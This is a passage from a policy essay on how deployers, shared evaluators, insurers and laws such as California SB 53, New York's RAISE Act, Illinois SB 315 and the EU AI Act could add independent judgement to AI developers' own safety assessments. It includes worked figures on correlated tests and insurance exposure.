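One thorough test that costs as much as ten quick ones might catch the flaw 70% of the time. The ten quick tests would clearly do better if they were independent. But if they overlap so much that they are worth only five independent tests, they catch the flaw 67% of the time, slightly less often than the thorough test. If they are worth six, they catch it 74% of the time, which makes them the better choice.

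That condition is hard to meet. According to the formula in the theory section, ten tests are equivalent to six independent ones only if the correlation between them is about 0.07 or less, though the formula is only a rough guide for tests that either catch a flaw or miss it. The panels of AI judges had average correlations of 0.21 and 0.39. If ten hospitals each tried the model on their own patients' notes, their results would probably be less correlated than the judges' were, but they would be more correlated if all ten used the same benchmark.

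A mixture may be safer if nobody knows how much the quick tests overlap. The table compares two possibilities. In the first, the quick tests are independent. In the second, half of all flaws are of a kind no quick test can catch, and each quick test catches 40% of the rest, so it still catches 20% overall. I assume half the money buys a smaller thorough test that catches 50% of both kinds of flaw.

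| How the deployers spend the money | Flaws caught if quick tests are independent | Flaws caught if half are invisible to quick tests |
|---|---|---|
| One thorough test | 70% | 70% |
| Ten quick tests | 89% | 50% |
| A smaller thorough test and five quick tests | 84% | 73% |

The mixture is nearly as good as the best choice in the first case and is the best choice in the second.

Sharing bad results also spreads false alarms. If each quick test has a 5% chance of finding a problem that isn't there, ten tests have about a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm. A deployer that hears of a bad result should therefore usually repeat the test before dropping the model, unless the possible harm is severe.

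Deployers may also be reluctant to publish what they find. A bank that reports that its chatbot revealed a customer's balance also discloses its own failure, not only the model's. An association could remove the bank's name and publish the finding. It should also list the tests that members have started, so that others can notice if a result never appears. To give deployers a reason to join and pay, it could keep the full reports for members and publish only the serious problems.

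#### When the shared evaluator becomes the single source

The fifty deployers might hire one expert evaluator. At first they would have two assessments of each model, the developer's and the evaluator's. As they came to trust the evaluator, they might stop reading system cards and cancel their own trials. They would then all share the evaluator's mistakes instead of the developer's.

A shared evaluator may make the same mistakes as the developer, since it may depend on the developer for access and use the same benchmarks. If its tests stay the same for years, developers may learn to build models that pass them. Credit-rating agencies were also shared evaluators, and the buyers of triple-A mortgage securities seem to have added very little judgement of their own.

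Deployers who pay for the evaluator have an advantage over those investors, because the banks selling the securities paid the agencies. Deployers can also check the evaluator's work. They could have another team repeat a fifth of its tests, as in the Gujarat experiment, or give it a model with flaws they already know about. Keeping part of the budget for members' own trials would make the evaluation somewhat less thorough, but members could then notice if the evaluator was wrong.

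### Insurers as assessors

An insurer that covers a deployer's AI losses has its own money at stake and doesn't profit from sales of the model. It can refuse cover, or charge less for a system with better safeguards. Insurers have paid for safety tests before, founding Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the new dangers of electricity.

So far, insurers have done little of this for AI. Trout and colleagues report that most of the risk from AI agents is unpriced and falls under ordinary policies that neither mention nor exclude it. Some insurers have begun to add exclusions. Trout and colleagues think limits on AI-specific cover could reach billions of dollars by 2030 if the industry cooperates, which implies that they are much lower now.

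The lead author and several others work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, and the rest include staff of insurers, brokers, Anthropic and OpenAI, so they have a commercial interest in this. Their evidence that insurers are complacent is also weaker than it looks, because it compares two surveys that asked different groups different questions. Nearly half of the Lloyd's underwriters in one survey thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, while only one in five businesses in the other said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. A business can manage a simple chatbot adequately without having a mature system for agents.

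The exclusions make sense for an insurer. Suppose it covers 1,000 deployers for up to £1 million each, and each has a 1% chance of a full claim in any year. If the claims are independent, the insurer expects to pay £10 million a year and has less than one chance in 500 of paying more than £20 million. But suppose 400 of the deployers use the same model, and a flaw in it could cause all 400 to claim in full at once, which would cost the insurer £400 million. If the chance of this is 1% a year, it adds only £4 million to the expected annual claims, but the insurer needs enough capital to survive the loss.

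Trout and colleagues report that three companies provide the models for over 80% of deployments. Two deployments picked at random therefore have at least a 21% chance of depending on the same company. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses they can't yet insure because too many could happen at once, such as losses from a failure at a model provider.

An insurer that won't pay for flaws in the developer's model leaves deployers uninsured against the errors they share. It is also weaker as a second judge, because it has little reason to look for those flaws. It will look instead at what the deployer has added, such as the instructions, the permissions and the staff who check the output. That is still useful, since many failures start in these additions and the developer can't examine them.

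Insurers could also end up sharing one judgement. Trout and colleagues recommend a joint database of incidents, standard application forms and a common scale for rating AI agents. The database would give every insurer more facts, but the common scale would make their judgements more alike. If the scale underrated some danger, they would all undercharge for it, much like the firms with a single risk model in Heinrich and colleagues' simulation.

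Past claims will be a poor guide for any insurer. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of task an agent can complete alone doubles about every four months, which would mean an eightfold increase during a one-year policy. They therefore want insurers to test each system directly and to keep testing it while the policy runs. Deployers would pay for the tests through their premiums but would get an assessment of their own system, which no system card can provide.

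### What the law requires

Most laws on advanced AI make developers disclose more about their own assessments. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and parts of the EU's AI Act as requiring developers to assess their risks, disclose how they manage them and report incidents. California's law has applied since January 2026 and allows 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York's takes effect in January 2027 and allows 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026).

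These duties give deployers more facts, and incident reports may be especially useful because they describe what went wrong after release. But neither state requires anyone else to judge whether the developer's conclusions are right.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, goes further than the other two laws by requiring developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year to hire an independent auditor every year. It otherwise follows the same template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the audits start in January 2028, a year after the rest of the law takes effect. The law also has rules on the auditor's access and on publishing the results, according to the bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

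Latham & Watkins (2026) call this a "compliance audit", a narrower task than judging whether a model is safe. An auditor might well discover that a developer had left its filters off for some users, as Anthropic did with its contractors, but could still pass a developer that fully follows a weak safety plan.

The developer also hires the auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did before the experiment. Duflo and colleagues note that auditors may guard their reputations more carefully in a market with only a few firms, but add that recent American history gives little reason to rely on this. Illinois could reduce the problem by choosing auditors at random and having someone repeat part of their work. The penalty for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that needs an audit.

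The EU's AI Act provides more opportunities for a second judgement, though some are optional. If a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, the European Commission's AI Office may conduct its own evaluation in addition to the developer's, or appoint independent experts to do so. This is the closest equivalent to EASA's role in aviation, but the Office doesn't have to examine every model before release.

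The Act has separate rules for high-risk uses, such as deciding who gets a loan. For some products, including many medical devices, an outside body must assess the system before it goes on sale, but for many others the developer does the assessment. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the EU has postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028.

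| Law | Whose judgement it adds to the developer's |
|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Nobody's |
| New York RAISE Act | Nobody's |
| Illinois SB 315 | An auditor's, on whether the developer complied |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The AI Office's, if it chooses to evaluate the model |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | An outside body's for some products, and some deployers' |

The three state laws apply to developers and don't require deployers to judge anything, whereas Lloyd's expects even a following underwriter to be able to work out a sustainable price. Under the EU's high-risk rules, deployers must follow the developer's instructions, monitor how the system performs and have people oversee it. Deployers defer to the developer when they follow its instructions, but monitoring could reveal that the developer was wrong about a particular hospital or bank.

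Before first using a high-risk system, public bodies and some private deployers, including lenders that use AI to score borrowers, must also assess how it could affect people's rights. This comes closer than anything in the state laws to making deployers form their own judgement. But in similar cases the Act lets them rely on the developer's existing assessment.
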